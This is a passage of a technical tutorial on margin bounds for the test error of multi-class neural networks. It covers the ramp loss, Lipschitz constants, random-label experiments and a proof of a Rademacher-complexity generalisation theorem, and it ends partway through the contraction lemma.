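# Margin bounds on the test error of multi-class neural networks, through Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

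## Classifiers with one score per class, and the gap between training and test error

A margin bound is a mathematical guarantee about how often a classifier will make mistakes on new data. It depends on how decisively the classifier gets its training examples right and how large its weights are, both of which can be measured after training. Vladimir Vapnik developed the idea for linear classifiers around 1980, and Peter Bartlett extended it to neural networks in 1996. Interest revived around 2017 because modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and older guarantees that weaken with each added weight give no information about such networks.

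Image recognition is the usual test case. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In general, a training set consists of n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), where x_i is a vector of d numbers (here pixel values) and y_i is one of k classes. The inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X. The theory assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from a single probability distribution, which can be unknown, and that future examples will come from the same distribution.

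A network of depth L turns an input x into a vector of k scores, one per class, by alternating weight matrices A_1, …, A_L with fixed functions φ_1, …, φ_L:

f(x) = φ_L(A_L φ_{L−1}(A_{L−1} ⋯ φ_1(A_1 x) ⋯ )).

The φ_i are activation functions with no trainable parameters. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. Another is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest entry in each group. The network predicts the class with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties. The maximum width W is the largest of d, k and the hidden layer sizes.

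The training error of f is the share of the n training examples that it misclassifies. The test error is the probability that f misclassifies a new example drawn from the distribution. Only the training error can be computed directly, so the subject is how far apart the two errors can be.

If a network is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, then implies that the training error is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the test error with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7 percentage points. The argument fails for a trained network because the choice of network depends on the same examples.

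The classical repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every network training might return. The set F of all these candidates is the hypothesis class. Uniform convergence to accuracy ε means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, training and test error differ by at most ε for all networks in F at once. Whichever one training picks, the guarantee applies to it. If F held only N networks, the chances of failure would simply add up, and the allowance would become

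√((ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

Choosing among a million networks instead of one raises the bound on the gap only from 0.7 to 1.4 points. But weights are real numbers, so F is infinite, and another quantity has to replace ln N. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) gives the typical result as a term of order √((C + ln(1/δ))/n), where C is some measure of the complexity of F, and most of the theory is about finding a good C.

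### Why counting fails

One candidate for C comes from counting labellings. However many networks F contains, they can label n examples in at most kⁿ ways, and Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that the number of labellings can replace N, with slightly worse constants. For two classes, the number of labellings is usually summarized by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the networks in F can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that, for ReLU networks with p weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of pL·ln(p/L) and pL·ln p. Counting labellings therefore more or less amounts to counting weights. This agrees with an older rule of thumb from Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid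 Generalization?* (1989), in which the number of examples that guarantees a test error of ε is of order p/ε, up to logarithms.

Networks used in practice don't follow this rule. A small Inception network (a convolutional design from Google) has 1.65 million weights, 33 for every CIFAR-10 training image. Even without the depth and logarithmic factors, √(p/n) is 5.7, which is vacuous as a bound since an error rate can't exceed 1. The trend is also wrong, because adding hidden units often lowers the generalisation error but raises any complexity measure based on the number of weights, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out.

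There used to be a hopeful reply to this. Perhaps the training algorithm only ever reaches a small, simple part of F, and this effective class has a modest complexity that nobody has yet worked out. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the idea with a very simple experiment. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label by a class picked at random, left the architecture and the optimiser's settings alone, and trained. With no connection between image and label there is nothing to learn, so a procedure confined to a simple class should have failed to fit the data. It fitted them almost perfectly:

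| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last column is for training without weight decay or data augmentation, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting, so the difference from the column beside it comes only from the labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images. Convolutional networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

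Counting arguments give a weak bound when F can produce every labelling of the sample. In that case ln N is n·ln k, the n cancels, and the allowance is at least √((ln k)/2), which is 1.07 for ten classes. More data does not help as long as the networks can still fit arbitrary labels. Golikov explains the difficulty without counting labellings. Large networks can fit the true training data together with extra, wrongly labelled data, so F contains a network with no training errors and a very high test error. A guarantee that has to cover both this network and one that generalizes well can be no lower than the first network's test error.

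Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any values at n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, along a direction that keeps them distinct. Each point then gets its own ReLU unit, which switches on between the preceding point and that one. Going from left to right, each new unit can correct the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points, so the output weights can be found one at a time by solving a triangular system of equations. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels as in the experiment, the network needs about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

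The experiment prompted a large literature on why overparameterised networks generalise. One main line of it looks for the answer in the training algorithm's preference for simple solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) traces this line and argues that no theorem yet links that sort of simplicity to low test error. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, recently followed up the experiment by training twenty convolutional networks, with different starting weights, on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The trained networks agreed on the training images. On test images their predictions were confident but no more accurate than chance, and the networks disagreed with one another, whereas twenty networks trained on the true labels largely agreed. One architecture can therefore represent many functions that agree on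 the training sample and differ elsewhere, so a useful bound must distinguish them by something other than their training error.

### The size of the weights

Twenty years before the random-label experiment, Bartlett had already proposed what that something could be, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996). The title continues "than the size of the network", a direct answer to Baum and Haussler. A full version appeared in a journal in 1998. Bartlett considered two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and a network with a single output whose sign is the prediction. The paper replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. A set of points counts towards this dimension only if, for some choice of one level per point, networks in the class can place their outputs at least γ above or below those levels in every combination. Networks with small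 weights cannot do this at many points, however many units they have.

Bartlett's theorem bounds the test error by the share of training examples that are misclassified, or classified correctly by a margin of less than γ, plus a term that grows with the fat-shattering dimension. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most a, then for fixed γ this term is of order (c·a)^{L(L+1)/2}·√((ln d)/n), up to logarithms, where c is a constant. The term does not depend on the number of units, so the bound can be finite even for two-layer networks with unlimited hidden units, whose VC dimension can be infinite.

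However, the bound depends very strongly on depth. In a three-layer network, doubling a multiplies the extra term by 64, and the term grows as 1/γ^L, compared with 1/γ in later bounds. The theorem also requires bounded activations such as the sigmoid, and Zhang and colleagues noted that it does not cover ReLU networks.

The principle still holds after the random-label experiment, at least in outline. In the two-layer construction above, if two inputs with different labels land close together on the line, the output has to change steeply between them, which requires large weights. To use this in a uniform convergence argument, we can sort the networks into nested classes by the size of their weights, prove a separate guarantee for each class, and split δ among the classes so that all the guarantees hold at once. A network with small weights then gets a stronger guarantee than one with large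 weights, even though both have the same architecture. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by Mikhail Belkin that fitting random labels does not by itself rule out margin bounds.

The experiment does not show whether networks trained on random labels end up with larger weights. Results with weight decay, a penalty on weight size during training, are mixed. With weight decay, AlexNet could no longer fit random CIFAR-10 labels, but Inception and the plain networks still could.

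The size of a network's weights means little on its own, because it can change without changing any prediction. Doubling the last weight matrix of a ReLU network, for example, doubles every score, so the highest score stays the highest. Weight size therefore has to be measured relative to the margin, which is roughly the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Doubling the last matrix also doubles the margins, so the ratio of weight size to margin stays the same.

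### Norms and Lipschitz constants

A deep network has many weight matrices, and there are several ways to measure how large a matrix is. Let A be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which sends the vector (u, v) to (3u, 4u + 5v).

| Norm | Definition | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, ‖A‖_σ | largest factor by which A stretches a vector in Euclidean length | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| Frobenius, ‖A‖_F | square root of the sum of squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
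| (2,1), ‖A‖_{2,1} | sum of the lengths of the columns | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| (2,1) of the transpose, ‖Aᵀ‖_{2,1} | sum of the lengths of the rows | 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40 |

Only the spectral norm takes some work to compute. The vector (1, 1) has length √2, and A sends it to (3, 9), which has length √90, so A stretches it by a factor of √45. This is the largest possible stretch, because the squares of the largest and smallest stretches are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, here 45 and 5. The table includes the last row because the main theorem for deep networks uses the transpose, and so adds up row lengths. For the data matrix, plain ‖X‖ always means the Frobenius norm.

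The choice of norm makes little difference for a 2 × 2 matrix but a large one for a wide layer. For example, the m × m identity matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm √m and (2,1) norm m.

The spectral norm has a special role because it controls how fast the scores can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant ρ if g(x) and g(x′) are never further apart than ρ times the distance between x and x′. For multiplication by A the smallest such constant is ‖A‖_σ. For the ReLU it is 1. For max-pooling it is 1 when the groups do not overlap, and at most √m when an entry can belong to m groups. Constants multiply when functions follow one another, so a network whose activations have constants ρ_1, …, ρ_L has Lipschitz constant at most

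ρ_1‖A_1‖_σ · ρ_2‖A_2‖_σ ⋯ ρ_L‖A_L‖_σ.

This is an upper bound, and the true constant can be much lower. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) made this product the core of its bound, which covers ReLU networks.

There is a geometric reason to compare the product with the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows that if the score of the correct class exceeds each rival's by more than ε times the Lipschitz constant of that difference, then no change to the input of length ε or less can alter the prediction. The larger the margin is relative to the Lipschitz constant, the larger the neighbourhood of the training example in which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same.

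Every bound to come has the same form. Pick a margin level γ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (complexity)/γ + (confidence term).

The complexity depends on the size of the weights and of the data, and it shrinks as n grows. The confidence term is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), which is tiny for a benchmark like CIFAR-10. Raising γ shrinks the middle term but makes more training examples count as failures, so the best γ depends on the distribution of the margins. A network that has fitted random labels on ten classes has a test error of about 0.9, so wherever the inequality holds, the right-hand side must be at least that large. Since the confidence term is negligible, this requires small margins, a large complexity, or both.

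## The margin of a multi-class classifier and the ramp loss

The margin compares the score of the correct class with the best of the other scores. For a vector of scores v = (v_1, …, v_k) and a class y, it is

M(v, y) = v_y − max_{j ≠ y} v_j,

and the margin of a network f on an example (x, y) is M(f(x), y). It is positive exactly when the correct class wins outright.

Two-class theory usually works with a single output g(x), labels −1 and 1, and the margin y·g(x), which is positive when the sign of the output matches the label. This is a special case of the definition above. If each class has its own score and g(x) is the score of class 1 minus the score of class −1, then M equals y·g(x) for either label. The scale is a matter of convention. Using g(x) and −g(x) as the two scores gives a margin of 2y·g(x). Guermeur (2017), in *Lp-norm Sauer-Shelah Lemma for Margin Multi-category Classifiers*,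 multiplies the multi-class margin by ½, which cancels the factor of 2. A margin level of γ in that paper is therefore a level of 2γ here.

When two classes share the highest score, the margin of the correct class is at most 0, but the tie-breaking rule may still pick that class. For example, a network whose weights are all zero gives every class a score of 0. A fixed tie-breaking rule then picks the same class for every CIFAR-10 image and is right on a tenth of them, even though no margin is positive. Trained networks can also produce ties. If the last activation φ_L is a ReLU, all k scores are exactly zero for any input on which the last matrix produces only negative numbers. Guermeur assigns all ties to a dummy category that counts as an error, so the error rate equals the probability that the margin is at most 0. Bartlett and colleagues allow any fixed tie-breaking rule, so the error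 rate can be lower than that probability but never higher.

### The ramp loss

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, so its average is the error rate. The ramp loss at margin level γ > 0 replaces this jump with a slope:

ℓ_γ(m) = 1 if m ≤ 0, 1 − m/γ if 0 < m < γ, and 0 if m ≥ γ.

A wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one with a margin of at least γ costs nothing, and a correct but hesitant one costs something in between. For every margin m,

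1[m ≤ 0] ≤ ℓ_γ(m) ≤ 1[m ≤ γ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left inequality holds because the ramp loss equals 1 at and below zero and is never negative. The right one holds because the ramp loss never exceeds 1 and vanishes from γ onwards.

Two chains follow by averaging. If f misclassifies x, some class other than y has the highest score, so that score is at least f(x)_y and the margin is at most 0. Averaging the left inequality over the distribution then gives

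test error ≤ P(M(f(x), y) ≤ 0) ≤ E ℓ_γ(M(f(x), y)).

Averaging the right inequality over the training set gives

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_γ(M(f(x_i), y_i)) ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ.

The fraction on the right is the empirical margin error. Uniform convergence will link the expected ramp loss in the first chain of inequalities to its training average in the second. The final bound then relates the test error to the empirical margin error, without the ramp loss.

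Here is a small example with three classes and γ = 1. The last two rows double all the scores.

| Scores | Correct class | Margin | 0-1 loss | Ramp loss | Counts towards margin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.2, −0.5) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2.0, 1.2, −0.5) | 2 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4.0, 2.4, −1.0) | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4.0, 2.4, −1.0) | 2 | −1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network predicts class 1 in every row. In the first row, the prediction is right but the margin is less than γ, so the three losses all differ.

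### Why not the 0-1 loss

A limit on the size of the weights would achieve nothing if we applied uniform convergence directly to the 0-1 loss, though that would be simpler than using the ramp loss. Multiplying all L matrices of a ReLU network by a small positive number c multiplies the scores by c^L and changes no prediction. ReLU networks with tiny weights therefore represent the same classifiers as ReLU networks with arbitrary weights, including the ones that fit random labels. With the ramp loss at a fixed γ, however, shrinking positive margins below γ increases the loss. If no score exceeds s in absolute value, no margin exceeds 2s, so the ramp loss is at least 1 − 2s/γ on every example. This is close to 1 when the scores are tiny compared with γ, however well the network classifies.

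The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant in the scores. If class 1 is correct and s > 0, the loss is 0 for the scores (s, −s) and 1 for (−s, s), yet the two pairs become arbitrarily close as s shrinks. The main theorem of *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) therefore does not apply to the 0-1 loss directly. Under the ramp loss, a change of t in the margin changes the loss by at most t/γ, so two networks with nearly equal scores on the training set have nearly equal losses. This lets us replace an infinite class of networks with a finite list and use the ln N argument from the finite case.

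The ramp loss is 1/γ-Lipschitz in the margin, and this factor enters the bound. As γ shrinks to zero, the ramp loss approaches the 0-1 loss, apart from the treatment of ties. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) writes the ordinary classification loss as the case γ = 0.

The exact shape of the ramp matters less, because the two chains above hold for every loss Guermeur allows. These are the non-increasing losses that fall from 1 at zero to 0 at γ, provided that raising γ never lowers the loss. Guermeur's definition permits jumps, but an argument that close scores give close losses needs a bounded slope. The straight line has the smallest maximum slope of any curve that drops from 1 to 0 over a length of γ.

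### A Lipschitz constant that does not depend on k

The ramp loss takes the margin as its input, while a network produces k scores. We must still show that a small change in the scores changes the margin only slightly. The right norm for measuring the change in the scores is ‖v‖_∞, the largest absolute value among the entries of v.

**Lemma.** If v and v′ differ by at most η in every coordinate, then M(v, y) and M(v′, y) differ by at most 2η.

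The score of the correct class changes by at most η, and so does the highest score among the other classes. To see the second claim, let j be the other class with the highest score in v. Since v′_j is at least v_j − η, the highest such score in v′ is at least the one in v minus η, and exchanging v and v′ gives the other direction. The margin is the difference between these two scores, so it changes by at most 2η.

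The constant 2 is the best possible. In the example above, lowering the first score by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 gives (1.9, 1.3, −0.5). With class 1 correct, the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the ramp loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a change of exactly 2η/γ.

The lemma does not depend on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, all 1,000 scores can move by η and the margin still moves by at most 2η, even though the Euclidean length of the change in the scores can be √1000·η, or about 32η. The lemma also holds for the Euclidean norm, because no coordinate of a vector is larger than its length. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that the constant improves to √2 in this norm. Only two scores matter for the change in the margin, and two changes a and b with a² + b² ≤ r² add up to at most √2·r.

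The ramp loss is a 1/γ-Lipschitz function of the margin, so as a function of the scores it is 2/γ-Lipschitz in the largest-coordinate norm and √2/γ-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, whatever k is. Theorems often use only a Lipschitz constant of this kind and a bound on the loss. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, states its results for any loss that is bounded and Lipschitz in the largest-coordinate norm. These results cover classification with the ramp loss, which has a bound of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2/γ, and regression with a squared error cut off at some maximum.

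### Rescaling and cross-entropy

The table shows that doubling the scores can change the ramp loss without changing any prediction. In general, multiplying all scores by c > 0 has the same effect on the loss as dividing γ by c, because ℓ_γ(c·m) = ℓ_{γ/c}(m). If a network classifies every training example correctly, with no ties, its smallest training margin is positive, so multiplying the last weight matrix by a large enough number raises all the training margins above any fixed γ. The empirical margin error becomes 0, but the test error does not change. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) calls this the scaling problem of bounds with a fixed margin level.

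Neither the raw margin nor the size of the weights means much on its own. Bartlett and colleagues found that networks trained on true and on random CIFAR-10 labels have similar distributions of raw margins. Their bound divides the margin by R_A·‖X‖/n, where R_A is computed from the weights.

Ordinary training tends to inflate the scale. Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which Wang and Scott (2023), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, write as

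ln(1 + Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(−(v_y − v_j))).

The cross-entropy depends on the scores only through the k − 1 pairwise margins v_y − v_j, and the margin M is the smallest of these. With two classes there is only one pairwise margin m, and the formula becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^{−m}). In the example with class 1 correct, the pairwise margins are 0.8 and 2.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.43. Doubling the scores lowers it to 0.19. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the last layer's weights is enough to keep reducing the loss.

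Cross-entropy uses all the pairwise margins, so it can differ a great deal between examples with the same M. For example, when M = 3, the cross-entropy is about 0.05 if one other class scores 3 points below the correct class and the rest score far lower, but it is about 3.9 if 999 other classes all score exactly 3 points below. The ramp loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on M.

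Cross-entropy has some of the properties that the theory needs from the ramp loss. It is at least ln 2 whenever the margin is 0 or less, so the average cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error rate. It is also 2-Lipschitz in the largest-coordinate norm. But it has no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong predictions can dominate the average, and the standard uniform convergence results assume losses between 0 and 1.

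The ramp loss is a bad choice for training because it is flat for negative margins, so its gradient there is zero and does not show how to correct a mistake. The 0-1 loss has the same defect, and Wang and Scott note that minimising it directly is often intractable. With three or more classes, minimising a convex function of M does not always lead to the best classifier, even with unlimited data. Suppose that some input belongs to classes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the loss is max(0, 1 − M). Equal scores give an average loss of 1. Raising the first score by t ≤ 1 gives 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t, which is worse, so training does not single out the most likely class. Minimising the cross-entropy does give class 1 the highest score. It therefore makes sense to train with a loss such as cross-entropy and to state the guarantee with the ramp loss.

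### Score margin and distance in input space

"Margin" also commonly means the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) criticizes the literature for using the word interchangeably for output margins (the M of this section), input margins (distance to the boundary in input space) and hidden margins (the same distance measured at an inner layer). Hidden margins have their own scaling problem. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves all the scores unchanged but can make the hidden margin between the two layers arbitrarily large.

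For a linear classifier with a single output w·x, the output and input margins are proportional, since the distance to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. For a deep network there is only the guarantee met earlier, that a margin which is large relative to the Lipschitz constant protects a neighbourhood of the input. If Λ is a Euclidean Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores, the √2 from the previous lemma gives the size of that neighbourhood. An example with margin m > 0 is at least

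m/(√2·Λ)

away from any misclassified point. The √2 has a geometric explanation, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses. In the space of scores, the closest tie between the correct class and its nearest rival is m/√2 away. In a recent tutorial, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the constant for other norms. If the largest-coordinate norm measures both inputs and scores, the √2 becomes the 2 of the lemma.

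With m = 0.8 and Λ = 10, the guaranteed distance is 0.057, and doubling the scores does not change it.

A point far from the boundary can have a tiny margin, so the converse of the inequality fails. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on tree ensembles, gives a one-dimensional example in which the score is e^{−1/|x − 1/2|} to the right of x = 1/2 and the negative of that to the left. At x = 0.6 the boundary is 0.1 away, but the score is only 0.000045. The slope never exceeds 0.55, so the Lipschitz bound (without the √2, since there is one score) guarantees a distance of only about 0.00008, over a thousand times smaller than the true distance.

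Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap in a convolutional network, using a variant of the bound that treats the last layer separately. After ordinary training, the median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while the harmful changes found by an attack algorithm had a median size of 0.97. Combining the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers overestimated the network's constant, which accounted for roughly a factor of 40 in the gap. They then trained networks for a larger guaranteed distance by adding √2·c·Λ to every wrong class's score during training, where c is the distance wanted. The median guarantee rose to 1.02. In a larger network trained on photographs of house numbers, the method raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 21% to 55% compared with weight decay, but it also raised the ordinary test error from 1.7% to 3.6%, so a greater distance from the boundary doesn't have to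 come with better generalisation.

Bartlett and colleagues blur the distinction between the score margin and the distance to the decision boundary in their closing remarks, where they describe the margin as "the distance an input must traverse before its label is flipped". They support this with a small experiment in which adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins flipped 5.86% of the predictions, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins. This is good evidence that the two quantities are related, but the rate of flips under random noise does not measure the distance to the nearest boundary point, and their theorem uses only the score margin.

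Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the distance to the decision boundary with the gap between the two highest scores more directly. They took 32 networks trained to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, estimated the distance for each test image with an attack, and checked whether the distance and the score gap ranked the images in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. So the score gap is often a decent stand-in for distance in networks of this kind, but the paper points out that a Lipschitz constant alone does not ensure this.

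Distance in input space also seems the less useful of the two ideas for predicting test error. Mouton and Theunissen (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, report that input margins do not generally predict which networks generalise well. They found the margins predictive only when they restricted the search for the nearest boundary point to the directions in which the data vary most.

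## Rademacher complexity and the basic margin bound

The test error is at most the expected ramp loss, and the average ramp loss on the training set is at most the empirical margin error. To bound the test error in terms of the empirical margin error, we need the expected and average ramp loss to be close for every network in the hypothesis class F. For a finite class of N networks, the bound on the gap between them depended on ln N. For infinite classes, Rademacher complexity can replace the ln N term.

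Fix a sample S of n examples, and let ε_1, …, ε_n be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. The Rademacher complexity of a class H of real-valued functions on this sample is

Rad_S(H) = E sup_{h ∈ H} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i h(x_i, y_i).

The expectation is over the signs only, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no function attains it. For each draw of signs, we look for the function in H that best matches them, taking high values where the sign is +1 and low values where it is −1. We then average the best score over all draws. Because the signs are random, a high average means that the class is flexible enough to match noise.

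The random-label experiment measures almost the same thing as Rademacher complexity. If the functions in H take only the values −1 and 1, then (1/n) Σ ε_i h(x_i, y_i) is the share of examples where h agrees with the random sign minus the share where it disagrees, which equals 1 minus twice the error rate of h on random labels. The complexity is therefore 1 if the class can fit every random labelling and 0 if it never does better than chance.

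The definition of Rademacher complexity varies between papers. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a factor of 2/n instead of 1/n and takes the absolute value of the sum. All results below use the definition above.

### Three examples

If H contains a single function, its complexity is 0 because each ε_i has mean zero. For the same reason, adding one fixed function to every member of a class does not change the class's complexity.

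At the other extreme, suppose that F can produce any combination of ramp losses of 0 and 1 on the training examples. The sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1. It then equals the number of positive signs, which is n/2 on average, so the complexity is ½. The test error bound in the theorem below includes twice the complexity, so it is at least 1 and therefore vacuous. Large networks with no limit on their weights can produce all these combinations of losses if the training inputs are all distinct, because they can fit any labelling with arbitrarily large margins. Fitting an example's true label gives a ramp loss of 0, and fitting any other label gives 1.

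The third example limits the size of the weights. Take the linear functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let v = Σ ε_i x_i. The sum Σ ε_i (w·x_i) equals w·v, which is largest when w has length B and points in the direction of v. The complexity is therefore (B/n)·E‖v‖. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

(E‖v‖)² ≤ E‖v‖² = Σ_{i,j} E[ε_i ε_j] (x_i·x_j).

When i ≠ j, the product ε_i ε_j is as often −1 as +1, so the term vanishes. When i = j, the product is always 1. This leaves Σ ‖x_i‖², which is ‖X‖², and so

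Rad_S ≤ B‖X‖/n.

If no input has norm greater than 1, then ‖X‖ ≤ √n and the complexity is at most B/√n. The only inequality in the argument is the one about averages, and it overestimates only slightly. The inequality is exact if the inputs are orthogonal, and about 25% too high if all the inputs are the same and n is large.

The input dimension d does not appear in this bound. Sutherland's lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* (2024) contrast this with an argument that replaces the set of weight vectors with a finite grid. For linear functions with the logistic loss, the grid argument gives ½√(d·ln(72n)) where the Rademacher argument gives 2. On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 inputs and n = 50,000 training images, the grid argument gives 108.

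### The theorem and its proof

Let F_γ be the class of functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ_γ(M(f(x), y)), one for each network f in F.

**Theorem.** Fix γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_γ(M(f(x_i), y_i)) + 2·Rad_S(F_γ) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof studies the worst gap between expected and average ramp loss over the whole class,

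G(S) = sup_{h ∈ F_γ} [E h(x, y) − (1/n) Σ_i h(x_i, y_i)].

*Step 1: G(S) is close to its mean.* Replacing one training example changes each average by at most 1/n, because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. The largest gap therefore also changes by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of n independent variables that changes by at most c when one of them changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a function exceeds its mean by no more than c·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2). To prove this, we reveal the variables one at a time and track the expected final value, which can vary by at most c at each step. Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which the function is an average. With c = 1/n we get

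G(S) ≤ E G(S) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

*Step 2: the mean is at most twice the Rademacher complexity.* Imagine a second sample of n fresh examples (x′_i, y′_i) from the same distribution, often called a ghost sample. The expected loss E h equals the expected average of h on the ghost sample. Moving this expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, because a function chosen after seeing the ghost sample can fit it better than one chosen beforehand. So

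E G(S) ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ_i [h(x′_i, y′_i) − h(x_i, y_i)].

Now swap the i-th example of the training set with the i-th example of the ghost sample. Both come from the same distribution, so the swap does not affect the expectation, but it reverses the sign of the i-th difference. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign ε_i without changing the right-hand side. Finally, we let the two halves of the sum choose their own best function. Each half then contributes one expected Rademacher complexity, since −ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i. This is where the factor 2 comes from:

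E G(S) ≤ 2·E Rad_S(F_γ).

The technique is known as symmetrisation.

*Step 3: from the expected complexity to the complexity on the sample.* The expectation E Rad_S(F_γ) depends on the unknown distribution, so we bound it using Rad_S(F_γ), which depends only on the sample. Changing one example changes Rad_S(F_γ) by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality also limits how far Rad_S(F_γ) falls below its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected complexity is at most Rad_S(F_γ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The complexity enters the bound with a factor of 2, so this step adds two more of these square roots to the one from Step 1. Steps 1 and 3 can each fail, so we give each a failure probability of δ/2, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ) and completes the proof.

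Bartlett and colleagues state this theorem as their Lemma 3.1, but with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). The proof in their appendix has ln(2/δ), so the printed lemma contains a slip. It makes almost no difference, since with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 the confidence term is 0.022 with the 2 and 0.020 without it.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify symmetrisation, the bounded-differences step and McDiarmid's inequality for a version of the argument with absolute values. They also make explicit a condition that textbooks usually skip, that the largest gap over the class must be a random variable. This is not guaranteed for an uncountable class, but it holds if the functions depend continuously on their parameters and the parameter space has a countable dense subset, because the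 supremum over that subset is then the same. Networks with real weights and continuous activations meet both requirements under the ramp loss. The 0-1 loss is not continuous in the weights, so it would need a separate argument.

The theorem reduces the problem to finding an upper bound on Rad_S(F_γ). In principle one could estimate this quantity directly, since Bartlett and Mendelson prove that one sample and one draw of signs are enough for a good estimate. But finding the function that correlates best with those signs is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes, so the usual approach is to bound the complexity in terms of simpler classes.

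### The contraction inequality

For two classes and a single output g(x), the ramp loss on example i depends only on g(x_i). The contraction inequality then bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses by that of the outputs, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the ramp loss.

**Lemma.** Let φ_1, …, φ_n be functions of one real variable, each with Lipschitz constant ρ. Then replacing every value h(x_i, y_i) by φ_i(h(x_i, y_i)) multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the class by at most ρ.

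The proof deals with one example at a time. Fix all the signs except ε_1, and write u_h for the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over ε_1 = 1 and ε_1 = −1 gives half of

sup_{h, h′} [φ_1(h_1) − φ_1(h′_1) + u_h + u_{h′}],

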